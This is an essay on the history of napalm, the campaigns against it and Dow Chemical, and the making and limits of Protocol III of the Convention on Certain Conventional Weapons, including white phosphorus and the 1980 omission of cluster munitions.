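# Napalm, Protocol III and the making of weapons norms

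## Napalm and the campaign against it, 1942–1972

Napalm, the best-known incendiary weapon, is petrol thickened into a gel that sticks to what it hits and keeps burning. American chemists developed it in 1942, and US forces used it in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. During the Vietnam War it became a symbol of cruelty, and in 1980 states restricted incendiary weapons in Protocol III of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose protocols each cover a kind of weapon. Some governments and campaigners now want rules for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Public revulsion at napalm came before the law, while armies still valued the weapon. How far the case can guide anyone today depends partly on how that revulsion arose and what it achieved.

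### A routine weapon

The chemist Louis Fieser led the work at Harvard. His group began with sticky gels of divinylacetylene, a chemical that had caused industrial explosions, then found that rubber mixed with petrol or benzene worked particularly well. They needed another thickener when Japan overran the Malayan rubber plantations in December 1941. *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* (Contakes and Jashinsky, 2016) describes how they used two aluminium salts, a naphthenate and a supposed palmitate, to turn petrol to gel at room temperature. An earlier mixture had needed heating, which was impractical on a battlefield. Fieser formed the name "napalm" from the names of the two salts. *Napalm in US Bombing Doctrine and Practice, 1942-1975* (Guillaume, 2016) notes that the gel gave flamethrowers a longer range and was easier for soldiers to handle than other incendiaries because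 it did not ignite by itself.

The properties that make napalm effective against buildings also cause terrible burns. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) reports that napalm covers large areas of the body and destroys both layers of skin, along with the nerve endings, tissue and muscle beneath. Many victims die, some by suffocation, and survivors often need lifelong treatment.

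Napalm was not controversial at first. Neer (2013) writes that it "was born a hero but lives a pariah" in *History of napalm origins at Harvard*, an excerpt from his book *Napalm: An American Biography*. US troops first used it in flamethrowers in Papua New Guinea in December 1943, and aircraft began dropping it two months later. Guillaume puts the wartime total at 14,000 tons but also quotes a figure of 16,500 tons for Japan in 1945 alone, so the quantity is uncertain. Its most destructive carrier was the M-69, a cluster of 38 small bombs built to break into a house and spray burning gel inside. The raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945 killed an estimated 84,000 civilians according to Guillaume, and probably over 100,000 people according to Prospect.

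Few people objected, for several reasons. Bombing doctrine held that a massive attack on an enemy's cities would break its industry and its will to fight, and the Allies treated urban workers as part of the war effort. American commanders also expected an invasion of Japan to kill more people than the fires. According to Peace News' review *Robert M. Neer, Napalm*, the public broadly supported the war, and neither the press nor the scientists raised much moral objection. Napalm also made up only about 5% of the incendiaries that the Allies dropped, so anyone troubled by the burning of cities had little reason to single it out.

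Fieser later said that he had not thought about napalm being used against civilians. Contakes and Jashinsky find this hard to believe. His memoir shows that the researchers had German and Japanese houses in mind from the start, and the bombs were tested in Utah on replicas of workers' housing, complete with furniture and children's toys.

### The rules at issue

Critics would later invoke two principles of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, against napalm. One requires armies to distinguish civilians from military targets and to spare the civilians. The other forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what a military purpose requires. An army can answer the objection that napalm burns civilians by choosing its targets more carefully, but that does not answer the objection that the burns are needlessly cruel, which applies to soldiers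 too.

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct. It is a legal norm when states have bound themselves to it, usually by treaty, and a social norm when people expect others to follow it and condemn those who don't, regardless of the law. Stigma is moral disgrace attached to a weapon, so that using it damages the user's reputation even where it is lawful. No treaty specifically restricted napalm between 1942 and 1972, but the campaign against it created stigma, and a social norm began to form.

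### Korea and the outcry of 1952

The United States and its allies dropped 32,357 tons of napalm on Korea between 1950 and 1953, about double the amount dropped on Japan. The New York Herald Tribune called napalm the "No. 1 Weapon in Korea" in October 1950, and United Nations communiqués mentioned it daily. But the reports treated napalm like any other munition and did not describe what it did to people.

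On 1 March 1952 the Guardian printed an article, "Life in Korea", that described in detail a person hit by napalm. Letters to the editor followed within two weeks. The Archbishop of York and the Women's Liberal Federation condemned the weapon in April, and the United Free Church of Scotland did so in June. Rosert argues that the article triggered the protest, and that it shocked readers because they had seen the word "napalm" for months without knowing what it meant. The order of events fits this argument, but the women's federation attributed its alarm to "information from various sources", so the article was probably not the only cause. The protest was mostly British and brief. Press interest fell within months and disappeared when the war ended.

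### From Russell's letters to the draft board

US-trained South Vietnamese pilots made the first known napalm strike of the Vietnam War in February 1962. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the first to attack the practice openly. He condemned American policy in Vietnam, including the use of napalm, in a letter in the New York Times of 8 April 1963, and the newspaper disputed his accusations the same day. Russell replied in May and returned to the subject in the Guardian in February 1964.

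Photographs of burned children began to appear in mass-circulation magazines in 1964, but according to Guillaume they caused no particular reaction. Three years later protesters were carrying such pictures through the streets, mainly because the war had changed. After the United States entered it openly in 1965, antiwar groups wrote open letters to President Johnson and bought newspaper advertisements, British members of parliament sent him telegrams, and in April 1965 the New York Times first mentioned napalm in its coverage of a demonstration. When the left-wing magazine Ramparts published colour photographs of mutilated victims in January 1967, they reached a large antiwar movement that could use them.

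The campaign against manufacturers started locally. In California the Redwood City Committee Against Napalm tried to keep a napalm bomb factory out of the town. It lost in court, but according to HistoryNet's review of Neer, the defeat led to the national campaign against Dow Chemical, which was by then becoming the main supplier. Other activists targeted the draft. In May 1968 nine of them seized about 600 draft files in Catonsville, Maryland, and burned them with homemade napalm. One of the nine was the Catholic priest Daniel Berrigan, who called Vietnam the "land of burning children".

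### Dow Chemical

In 1965 the Air Force adopted a new napalm formula with polystyrene as a main ingredient, and the government invited Dow, a leading polystyrene producer, to bid for the contract. The business was so small that none of the company's three top leaders knew about it when the protests began.

Pickets appeared in 1966, and students at Berkeley held the first campus demonstration that October. The conflict peaked in October 1967. At Harvard, 250 students shut a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, police broke up a sit-in with clubs and tear gas. Haan (2019), in *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*, identifies this as the first use of tear gas on an American campus. *Time* counted at least 65 people hurt, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing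 Napalm (1967-1969)* gives 85, ten of them police officers. In all, more than 200 campus protests took place.

The students wanted Dow to stop making napalm and universities to bar its recruiters. Later they also asked universities to sell their Dow shares. The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights organisation of health workers, had received five Dow shares as a gift. In March 1968 it asked for a shareholder vote on a rule against selling napalm unless the buyer gave reasonable assurance that it "will not be used on or against human beings". When Dow objected, the committee proposed in 1969 that the company not make napalm.

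Contakes and Jashinsky distinguish three charges behind these demands: that the war was unjust, that US forces were using napalm indiscriminately, and that napalm was too cruel to use against people. Dow answered these charges unevenly. Its chairman, Carl Gerstacker, first described the company as "a supplier of goods to the defense department and not a policy maker". To critics, this sounded like the German industrialists at Nuremberg after 1945 who said they had been following orders. The New York Review of Books published a sharper version of the argument, that a company has less excuse than a soldier because it is free to turn down an order, while a soldier acts under discipline.

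Dow's president then answered the comparison in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (Doan, 1967). He wrote that Dow had made its own moral judgement of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He said that the US government was representative and Hitler's was not, and that Dow would withdraw its support from despotic leaders. He accepted that history might prove the company wrong and said it was willing to be judged. He also quoted soldiers who credited napalm with saving American lives.

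This is a serious answer to the charge about the war, but Dow had a weaker answer to the charge about civilians. In 1967 its board spent two days on the moral questions. It relied on Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's assurance that forces did not use napalm indiscriminately, and on doctors' reports of few or no napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals. But hospital counts leave out the many victims napalm kills outright. McNamara's assurance depended on the military's own rules of engagement, which in effect treated villagers as legitimate targets if they neither moved to designated hamlets nor drove out the Viet Cong, so pilots could burn a village without breaking the rules. Contakes and Jashinsky fault Dow for never pressing the point. In 1969 Doan told protesters that he would try to get out of the contract if they could prove that napalm was falling primarily on civilians, which was much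 harder to show than that it was hitting them unlawfully.

Dow had little financial reason to keep making napalm. Doan put napalm sales for 1966 at about $5 million, less than half of one per cent of the company's total, and expected a quarter of one per cent in 1967. Other accounts differ on the details (ten employees in one, about a hundred in another), but all describe a tiny business. Dow used this to show that it was acting on principle, an argument that later hurt its case in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission had let Dow keep the napalm proposal off the ballot. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Tamm (1970) observed that by its own account management made napalm "not because of business considerations, but in spite of them". He reasoned that if this was true, the choice was political, and managers had no better claim to make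 it than the shareholders did. Dow gave way and held the vote in May 1971. Fewer than 3% of voting shareholders supported the proposal, a result that Justice Marshall cited when the Supreme Court declared the case moot in January 1972.

By then Dow had been out of the napalm business for two years. Its contract expired in May 1969, and hardly anyone noticed for months; Time, in *Corporations: Dow Drops Napalm*, reported that students at Notre Dame locked up a recruiter over a product the company no longer made. Dow's reason for stopping is still disputed. Guillaume says that the protests led Dow to cease production. Haan notes that the company never conceded this, but thinks that the controversy and the shareholder campaign "almost certainly" had an effect, since production ended around the time of the 1969 shareholders' meeting. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that Dow lost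 the bidding for a new contract and calls the link to the protests unclear. It was rumoured at the time that Dow bid high on purpose, which would reconcile these accounts, but the company's official history contains no evidence for it. The board had also renewed the contract in 1968, after two years of protest and a presentation by antiwar clergy and students. Pressure may well have made Dow glad to lose the business, but it remains unproven that Dow gave it up for that reason.

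The protests did Dow little measurable harm. Doan could detect no effect on sales. Dow interviewed 9,595 students on campuses in one recruiting season, 900 more than the year before, and Time reported that some of them came to defy the demonstrators. The company's chief recruiter worried more about sensitive students who would not push through a crowd to be interviewed and so would not appear in any count.

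Most Americans had little sympathy for protesters in general. In 1968, Gallup found that 56% approved of how the Chicago police had dealt with antiwar demonstrators and 31% disapproved. In March 1969, more than 80% wanted colleges to expel student demonstrators who broke the law, according to *Anti-Student Backlash Noted By Gallup Poll* in The Harvard Crimson. Neither question mentioned Dow or napalm, and someone who wanted the students expelled could still have found napalm repellent.

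### Trang Bang and the limits of the campaign

The photograph most people now associate with napalm was taken on 8 June 1972, after a South Vietnamese aircraft dropped napalm by mistake on the village of Trang Bang. It shows a naked, burned nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc, running down the road with other children. It won a Pulitzer Prize for Nick Ut of the Associated Press, whose authorship others have disputed since 2025. The United States had trained the pilots and supplied the napalm but did not fly the mission, though many people remember it as an American strike. The photograph revived attention as protest was fading, but it came too late to explain the campaign, which was already seven years old, or Dow's exit three years earlier.

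The campaign changed napalm's reputation. Honours for Fieser gave way to criticism after 1966, and he eventually urged President Nixon to seek an international agreement outlawing napalm. When Harvard's official gazette described his career in 1977, it listed antimalarial drugs, cortisone and vitamin K, but not napalm. People still associate Dow with napalm, although the company makes hundreds of products.

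The bombing continued after Dow stopped supplying napalm. A subsidiary of the American Electric Company took over the contract, according to Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, and protesters in Long Beach were targeting it by December 1969. US forces dropped about 388,000 tons of napalm on Indochina between 1963 and 1973, twelve times the total dropped in Korea. Guillaume dates the peak to April 1972, almost three years after Dow stopped. North Vietnam had just begun a major offensive, which suggests that battlefield demand, rather than reputation, determined how much napalm was used.

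American use of napalm fell steeply only after the Vietnam War, and it never returned to its wartime level. Guillaume attributes much of this decline to the military, which concluded that massive firepower had failed in Vietnam and turned to weapons it could aim more precisely; the stigma and the later treaty then outweighed any tactical value napalm still had. In an interview with Mark Thompson of Time, Neer (2013) lists protest as one of several causes, along with battlefield defeat, popular culture, international law and the development of alternative weapons. These causes overlapped in time, and nobody has measured how much the protesters contributed.

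## Protocol III: how it was agreed, what it forbids and how it has held

Diplomats began work on restricting napalm before the Vietnam protests and finished after them. In 1956, three years after the Korean War, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, issued draft rules to protect civilians in wartime. Among conventional weapons, the draft would have prohibited only incendiary and delayed-action weapons. Rosert links the choice of incendiaries to the attention napalm had received in Korea. Governments did not turn the draft into a treaty.

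The United Nations took up napalm during the Vietnam War. In 1970 Secretary-General U Thant asked states to prohibit or restrict it along with weapons of mass destruction, although napalm counts as a conventional weapon. A second Secretary-General's report, in October 1972, dealt only with napalm and other incendiaries, and the General Assembly kept criticising their use and demanding a prohibition. The ICRC worked more systematically. Its experts met twice in 1973 and sorted suspect weapons into five categories, one of them incendiaries, but proposed no rules, according to Levie's *Prohibitions and Restrictions on the Use of Conventional Weapons* (1994).

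Governments then discussed these weapons in Geneva from 1974 to 1977, at a diplomatic conference on the law of armed conflict. Sweden led a group of seven states that wanted to ban napalm; the others were Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. By the end, most delegations agreed that the law should restrict incendiary weapons, but they disagreed on how. The conference recommended a separate meeting by 1979, and the General Assembly convened one. After preparatory talks in 1978 and 1979, the new conference met in September 1979 and again from 15 September to 10 October 1980.

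### Rival drafts and a late agreement

Sweden, Mexico and their allies still wanted a total ban, and several more states, including Austria, Ghana and Venezuela, had joined them. A 1979 working text included a ban as one option: "It is prohibited to use incendiary weapons." Norway had left the group and joined Denmark in proposing to protect civilians fully and soldiers with some exceptions. Australia and the Netherlands submitted much weaker drafts.

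The hardest question was whether to protect soldiers as well as civilians. Extending the rule to soldiers would take away most of napalm's battlefield value, whereas protecting only civilians would limit where an army could use it. Opponents of a ban presented studies meant to show that incendiaries did some jobs better than other weapons.

The United States resisted limits on battlefield use. In 1979 the Soviet Union was among the states that proposed protecting combatants, but it would approve a protocol only if the United States did, so it risked little by supporting a strict rule that the Americans opposed. According to Levie, the US delegation complained that Soviet diplomats were using this opposition to make the United States look like the main obstacle.

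The United States gave way in the last days of the conference, and the Soviet Union followed. Rosert attributes this to the memory of the Vietnam protests and the persistence of Sweden's group, and quotes a Guardian report of 8 October 1980 that the group had "shamed the U.S., and maybe the Soviet Union too, into a concession". There was hardly any public pressure at the time. The two newspapers Rosert studied carried only two articles about the conference, both reporting that it had ended. But delegates believed the public expected a result on napalm. Yves Sandoz of the ICRC wrote that an agreement without a protocol on incendiaries would have looked like "a fire-brigade which had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe".

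Shame may explain why Washington accepted a protocol at all, but concessions in the text also made it much easier for a military power to accept. Negotiators had exempted munitions that combine fire with blast or penetration, removed every mention of napalm and left soldiers unprotected.

### What the text says

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Incendiary Weapons* (1980) has two articles. Article 1 defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, through flame or heat from a chemical reaction. Napalm bombs and flamethrowers fit this definition. The article excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are "incidental", such as smoke shells and flares. It also excludes combined munitions, such as armour-piercing shells, if their incendiary effect is designed for use against military objectives such as vehicles or installations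 and not specifically to burn people.

Article 2 contains the rules:

- Paragraph 1 forbids attacks on civilians or civilian objects with incendiary weapons.
- Paragraph 2 forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiaries on a military target inside a "concentration of civilians", which may be anything from an inhabited town to a column of refugees.
- Paragraph 3 forbids attacks on such a target with other incendiaries, such as ground-launched rockets, unless it is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to spare them.
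- Paragraph 4 forbids attacks on forests and other plant cover, unless they hide combatants or other military objectives or are military objectives themselves. Armies often burn a forest precisely to expose an enemy, so the exception removes much of the protection.

### Four attacks on one town

Suppose that a small town has an army barracks at its centre, and that the attacking state has accepted the protocol without reservations.

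If an aircraft drops napalm on the barracks, the attack violates paragraph 2. The barracks is a lawful target for other weapons, but it stands among civilians, and the prohibition applies "in all circumstances", however carefully the pilot aims. Levie thinks this goes too far because it encourages armies to put military targets in towns. He recalls that North Vietnam gathered supplies around Hanoi once it realised that American aircraft would not attack there. The comparison is imperfect because the area around Hanoi was off limits to all air attack, whereas paragraph 2 bans only incendiary weapons and leaves the attacker free to use explosives within the general law. Paragraph 2 also covers only targets within a concentration of civilians, so it would probably not apply if the barracks stood in open country with a few farmhouses nearby, though the general duty to spare civilians would.

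Incendiary rockets fired from the ground at the same barracks may be lawful. The attack violates paragraph 3 if houses adjoin the barracks, but if wide open ground surrounds it, the attacker can argue that it is clearly separated from the civilians. The protocol sets no minimum distance, and it defines feasible precautions as those practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. In a 2010 critique of the protocol, Human Rights Watch objected that unguided artillery often misses and that burning material spreads widely even when the artillery hits its target. It added that the looser rule covers ground launchers, which rebel groups are more likely to have than aircraft.

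Levie also finds the wording of paragraph 3 ambiguous. The paragraph covers incendiaries "other than air-delivered" ones, and he thinks a lawyer could read this as letting aircraft use the exception too. That reading is hard to reconcile with the absolute prohibition in paragraph 2.

An airburst white phosphorus smoke shell could burn the same houses without violating the protocol. White phosphorus ignites in air and causes severe burns, often down to the bone. Armies use it mainly for smoke and illumination. A shell designed primarily to make smoke is not an incendiary weapon under Article 1, so none of the rules in Article 2 apply. This seems to hold even if the gunners want to start fires, because the definition depends on the weapon's design, not its user's intention. The attack may still be illegal under general humanitarian law. In *Uncontrolled Burn*, a Human Rights Watch report, Docherty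 (2026) argues that airbursting white phosphorus over populated areas is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. But the attacker can dispute that case by case, which it could not do if paragraph 2 applied.

Finally, Protocol III does not forbid an aircraft from dropping napalm on soldiers in a remote trench, because they are not civilians and no civilians are nearby. If the soldiers were hiding in a wood, the exception in paragraph 4 would allow the attacker to burn the wood as well. The older ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering still applies, because the CCW leaves states' other obligations in place, but the protocol does not settle whether napalm violates that ban. The protocol therefore does not adopt the argument, which protesters had made against Dow, that napalm is too cruel to use on anyone. Levie predicted that people would nevertheless claim that Protocol III bans napalm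 and protects combatants.

### Membership and the American reservation

Protocol III entered into force in December 1983, and states have been slow to join. Human Rights Watch counted 107 parties in November 2010, and Rosert counted 115 in April 2018. The CCW itself had 128 parties in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Protocol III cannot have more parties than the convention, and it may have fewer because a state can join the convention by accepting any two of its protocols. In 2010, Israel, South Korea and Turkey were among the CCW members that had not accepted Protocol III.

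The United States signed the convention in 1982 and ratified it with two other protocols in 1995. It accepted Protocol III only in January 2009, with a reservation that kept its right to use incendiaries against military targets among civilians where "it is judged" that they would cause fewer casualties or less collateral damage than alternative weapons. Under this reservation, an American aircraft could drop napalm on the barracks in the example above if its commander expected high explosives to kill more townspeople.

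There is a humanitarian argument for the reservation, since fire might, for instance, destroy a store of dangerous germs that an explosion would scatter over a town. Levie, who wanted the United States to join, had suggested in 1994 that a reservation or a statement of understanding could cure the defect he saw in paragraph 2. Human Rights Watch argues that the reservation defeats the protocol's purpose of protecting civilians and is invalid under the law of treaties. By 2010, 17 parties had objected to the reservation and none had expressly accepted it.

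The reservation arguably serves the same purpose, since it applies only where incendiary weapons would do less harm than the alternatives. In practice it is weak because it does not specify who makes that judgement or on what evidence, and after an attack nobody can observe what another weapon would have done. The negotiators had avoided this problem for air attacks by making the rule absolute, and the reservation brings it back.

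### Use since 1980

Rosert, drawing on Human Rights Watch, reports that forces used incendiary weapons in at least 16 conflicts between 1980 and 2018. Users included Argentina, Israel, Turkey, the Soviet Union and later Russia, the United States and, towards the end of the period, the Syrian government. Ground-launched incendiary rockets have also hit places in Ukraine since 2014.

The figure of 16 is a poor measure of compliance because it includes white phosphorus, which usually falls outside the definition, and states that never accepted the protocol. States that have accepted it can still lawfully use napalm against troops in open country. American forces dropped Mk-77 firebombs, which resemble napalm, on the way to Baghdad in 2003. The United States did not accept Protocol III until 2009, and paragraph 2 would have applied only if the targets were among civilians. Human Rights Watch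 cites these bombs as evidence that air-dropped incendiaries remain part of modern warfare, not as a breach of the protocol.

The best-documented harm to civilians comes from white phosphorus. During a 22-day operation in Gaza in 2008 and 2009, Israeli forces burst American-made white phosphorus smoke shells over crowded districts. Each shell scattered burning wedges over a radius of about 125 metres. According to Human Rights Watch, the attacks killed 12 civilians, wounded dozens and set fire to buildings, including a school and a hospital. The Israeli military first denied using white phosphorus, then said it had used it only for smoke, and finally called such uses "standard and legal". It added that smoke had often let it avoid firing far more dangerous explosives.

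Docherty verified 23 cases in which Israeli forces fired white phosphorus in southern Lebanon from March to May 2026. Israel was not a party to the protocol in 2010, but joining alone would not have changed much, because Article 2 does not cover the same smoke shells even when a party fires them over a town.

Docherty therefore turns to the Martens Clause, which has appeared in several treaties since 1899. Where no specific treaty applies, it protects people through established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. She concludes that white phosphorus munitions violate the last two of these standards. But they leave much more room for argument than a rule about aircraft and towns, and Docherty also calls for stronger and more specific law.

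### Attempts at revision

In 2010 Human Rights Watch proposed several ways to close the gaps in Protocol III. Defining incendiary weapons by their effects rather than their design would bring white phosphorus shells under the protocol. Making paragraph 3 as strict as paragraph 2 would rule out ground-launched incendiary rockets in populated areas. Only a complete ban would protect soldiers in trenches. Each change would also limit what armies can do. White phosphorus smoke blocks infrared sights and so protects tanks from guided missiles, and an army that could not use it near a town might choose explosives instead.

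The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block any of these changes, and Russia has repeatedly obstructed the meetings where states might discuss them. In November 2023 it objected to the presence of observers, and the whole annual meeting took place informally. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* notes that the final document did not mention incendiary weapons. A year later Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists incendiary weapons among the subjects on which states were using consensus to block progress. According to a draft report by the United Nations (2025), the purpose of the 2025 meeting was to take the administrative and procedural decisions needed to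 continue work in 2026.

Russia's recorded objections in these meetings are about observers and procedure, and they don't include an argument against revising Protocol III. They have much the same effect as one, because a meeting that spends its time on who may attend doesn't get to the protocol's text.

The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was the obvious occasion for a formal review. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The week ended in a night of bargaining over autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The conference adopted a final declaration, but neither Løvold nor EconoTimes reports any decision on incendiary weapons. Campaigners had already begun to look to the General Assembly. In September, Human Rights Watch's *White Phosphorus* (2026) urged governments to raise the issue at the Assembly's disarmament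 meeting in October. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states as a treaty would.

### The dispute over stigma

Rosert accepts that Protocol III is legally weak but argues that the social norm against incendiary weapons, and napalm in particular, is strong. In Rosert's view, violations do not disprove a norm if others condemn them. Uses of incendiaries since 1980 have drawn heavy criticism and calls to tighten the protocol, which Rosert takes as signs that the norm is robust. Human Rights Watch, however, argued in 2010 that continued use by both parties and non-parties showed that Protocol III had failed to create a stigma.

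Rosert and Human Rights Watch disagree partly because Rosert looks at how people react to the use of a weapon, while Human Rights Watch looks at whether forces go on using it. A stigma can exist without preventing every use, since a government may accept the damage to its reputation when it badly wants the military advantage. But Rosert's test would be too easy to pass if any criticism counted. Much of the criticism comes from humanitarian organisations, including Human Rights Watch itself, and their protests are weaker evidence of a norm among states than protests by other governments would be.

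Daily reports of napalm in Korea before March 1952 met with silence. Similar silence about white phosphorus in Gaza would count against Rosert's reading, but the response was very different, and Israel at first denied using it. A government that expected no disgrace would have had little reason to deny it. This is evidence of some stigma, though a weak one, since Israeli forces were using white phosphorus again in Lebanon in 2026.

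How well the norm has held must be judged separately for napalm and for other incendiaries. Almost all the recent uses of incendiaries that Human Rights Watch listed in 2010 involved white phosphorus, in Chechnya, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia, Gaza and Afghanistan. The exception was the Mk-77. We can learn little from these cases about napalm, which Neer still found to be the object of "near universal antipathy". The stigma on napalm appears strong, but its disappearance from most battlefields is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because armies were also turning to more precise weapons.

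White phosphorus carries less stigma than napalm, and the protocol may be partly responsible. It excludes smoke shells, so their users can defend them as lawful, much as the Israeli military did in Gaza when it called its smoke munitions "standard and legal". Scholars call it a permissive effect when a norm against one thing makes similar things it does not cover seem acceptable. The Gaza case is consistent with such an effect but cannot prove it, since armies fired white phosphorus long before 1980 and might have defended it in much the same way without the treaty.

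## Cluster munitions: why a similar weapon escaped regulation in 1980

Cluster munitions were on the agenda alongside napalm when the CCW talks began in 1978, but they escaped any restriction. A cluster munition is a container that scatters many small explosive submunitions over an area. Diplomats in the 1970s usually discussed them as fragmentation weapons. They endanger civilians during an attack, because submunitions can land well outside the target, and afterwards, because those that fail to explode can kill or maim anyone who disturbs them, sometimes decades later.

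States had proposed restrictions on seven kinds of weapon, including landmines and fuel-air explosives. In 1980 they agreed protocols on three: weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect (Protocol I), mines and booby traps (Protocol II) and incendiaries (Protocol III). Rosert finds the omission of cluster munitions puzzling because they resembled napalm in the respects that usually explain such outcomes. Both weapons killed many of their victims and left survivors disabled. US forces used both heavily in Vietnam, so neither was obsolete, and the same states discussed both in the same meetings. Rosert attributes the different outcomes to salience, the amount of attention an issue receives, which need not match the problem's severity.

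### How attention could lead to a rule

Researchers usually attribute a new norm to norm entrepreneurs, the people or organizations that work to create it, and treat public attention as a result of their campaigns. Rosert accepts that campaigns raise attention but argues that earlier attention also influences which campaigns begin and which succeed.

In her model, attention depends first on journalists, who choose stories partly for their news value. They are more drawn to an issue that involves an unexpected event, an identifiable victim or a controversy, and follow-up events keep it in the news. Once coverage passes a certain threshold, it tends to reinforce itself and grow quickly until readers tire of the issue or a newer one displaces it. A once-prominent issue is easier to revive because people recognise it.

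Attention makes norm entrepreneurs more likely to hear of an issue and to think a rule achievable. It makes mobilisation easier, since people protest more readily about something they already know. It strengthens social pressure, which means publicly blaming governments or companies for their conduct or praising those that support a norm. Framing, the way people describe an issue and the associations they give it, also depends on attention, because even a powerful description has no effect on an audience that never comes across it.

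If Rosert is right, we should find that napalm drew more attention than cluster munitions before it drew more mobilisation and pressure. We should also find that critics described the two weapons in similar terms, but described napalm much more often.

### What the newspapers and meeting records contain

Rosert tested this in a study published online in 2018 and in print in 2019. She searched the New York Times and the Guardian from January 1945 to October 1980, together with the meeting records of the General Assembly, the conferences that grew out of the ICRC's work, and the CCW conference. She found 3,138 documents, all but 251 of them newspaper articles, and coded 4,594 passages in them.

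| What Rosert counted | Napalm | Cluster munitions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press passages | 3,245 | 445 | 7.3 |
| Mobilising events in the press, such as demonstrations and public statements | 690 | 49 | 14 |
| Press statements blaming users or producers | 734 | 89 | 8.2 |
| Passages in General Assembly debates | 288 | 14 | 20.6 |
| Passages in the ICRC-related conferences | 312 | 81 | 3.9 |
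| Passages in the CCW conference | 174 | 35 | 5.0 |

Napalm led on every measure, but the three press measures are not independent, because Rosert took them all from the same articles. A demonstration that neither newspaper covered does not count as mobilisation. Blame rose roughly in proportion to coverage, with about 23 statements of blame per 100 press passages for napalm and 20 for cluster munitions. The gap in mobilisation was wider, at about 21 events per 100 passages for napalm and 11 for cluster munitions, so something besides the amount of coverage must have moved people to act.

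Rosert attributes the different outcomes to how people described the two weapons. Critics called both deadly and indiscriminate, and mentioned children in connection with both. But in the records, speakers and writers linked napalm with fire 430 times and mentioned burns 248 times, while their most common terms for cluster munitions included "anti-personnel", "fragments" and "area effect", which convey little about what happens to a body. They mentioned specific injuries and effects 403 times for napalm and 21 times for cluster munitions. They associated napalm with fear 78 times and cluster munitions only twice. Neer quotes an American pilot as saying that "people have this thing about being burned to death".

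Descriptions of the two weapons differed in kind as well as in number, which makes it harder to explain the outcome by attention alone. Rosert treats framing and salience as complementary, since cluster munitions had a vaguer image than napalm and fewer people saw it. Fear of fire can't be the whole explanation either. Napalm caused little protest in 1945, when it burned far more people in Japan than the Guardian's readers had heard about in 1952.

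The order of events in Korea gives the model modest support. Napalm received fairly heavy coverage for 12 months before the first statements of blame, and for almost two years before the first mobilisation, in the spring of 1952. The support is only modest because a weapon has to appear in the news before anyone can write to the newspaper about it. The order is less clear in Vietnam. Bertrand Russell attacked the use of napalm in 1963, two years before the steep rise in coverage, and from 1967 to 1970 the press wrote more about protests against napalm than about its use in the war, so the protesters were producing much of the attention themselves.

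### How the cluster proposal faded

Press coverage did little to bring cluster munitions into the negotiations. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, traces the proposal to prohibit some of them to a group of military and medical experts whom the Swedish government convened in the early 1970s. In 1974 Sweden and its six partners proposed a ban on cluster warheads whose bomblets eject large numbers of small fragments or pellets. They thought this would be easier to achieve than a ban on all fragmentation weapons that cover a large area.

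The ICRC also took up both weapons after reviewing inhumane weapons systematically. The UN secretaries-general concentrated on napalm, and the General Assembly passed resolutions solely on incendiaries in 1973, 1974 and 1975 but did not mention cluster munitions until 1976. Rosert infers that salience influenced the secretaries-general more than the ICRC. For Sweden and the ICRC, expert knowledge could partly substitute for public attention.

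The United States and several European countries attacked the proposal when government experts met in Lucerne in 1974, but delegates went on discussing it. They mentioned napalm 5.8 times as often as cluster munitions that year and only 2.6 times as often in 1975. When experts met again in Lugano in 1976, the two sides were, if anything, further apart, and discussion soon moved to weapons on which agreement looked more likely. The ratio rose to 4.4 that year, mainly because mentions of napalm rose from 94 to 148, while those of cluster munitions fell only from 36 to 34. The wider gap was probably a result of the sponsors' retreat, not a cause of it.

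By the time of the preparatory talks for the CCW conference, only Mexico was still pressing for a ban on cluster munitions. No working group took up the subject, and no state submitted a draft protocol on it to the main conference, where delegates were busy with the details of existing drafts.

Borrie thinks that Sweden and its partners lost interest in banning cluster munitions because a ban would not attract the largest users. This suggests a rival explanation, that cluster munitions and napalm were less alike than Rosert assumes. Heavy use in Vietnam shows that both had been valuable, but in the 1970s NATO armies were preparing to stop a Soviet-led tank attack in Europe. They were introducing submunitions that could pierce armour as well as kill soldiers, and all militaries regarded the anti-armour role as legitimate and essential. American use of napalm, meanwhile, fell steeply after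 Vietnam. Sweden's group may have given up on cluster munitions but persisted with napalm because the great powers expected to need napalm less.

The final text also placed few limits on those powers, since Protocol III still let armies use napalm against troops in the open. But negotiators could have weakened the cluster proposal similarly, for instance by banning only cluster attacks on targets inside towns, and nobody brought such a draft to the main conference. On napalm, delegates believed that the public expected a result, and they kept bargaining until they found wording that Washington would accept. Most plausibly, military interests limited how strict any rule could be, and public attention helped determine which weapon was regulated.

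### How well the explanation holds up

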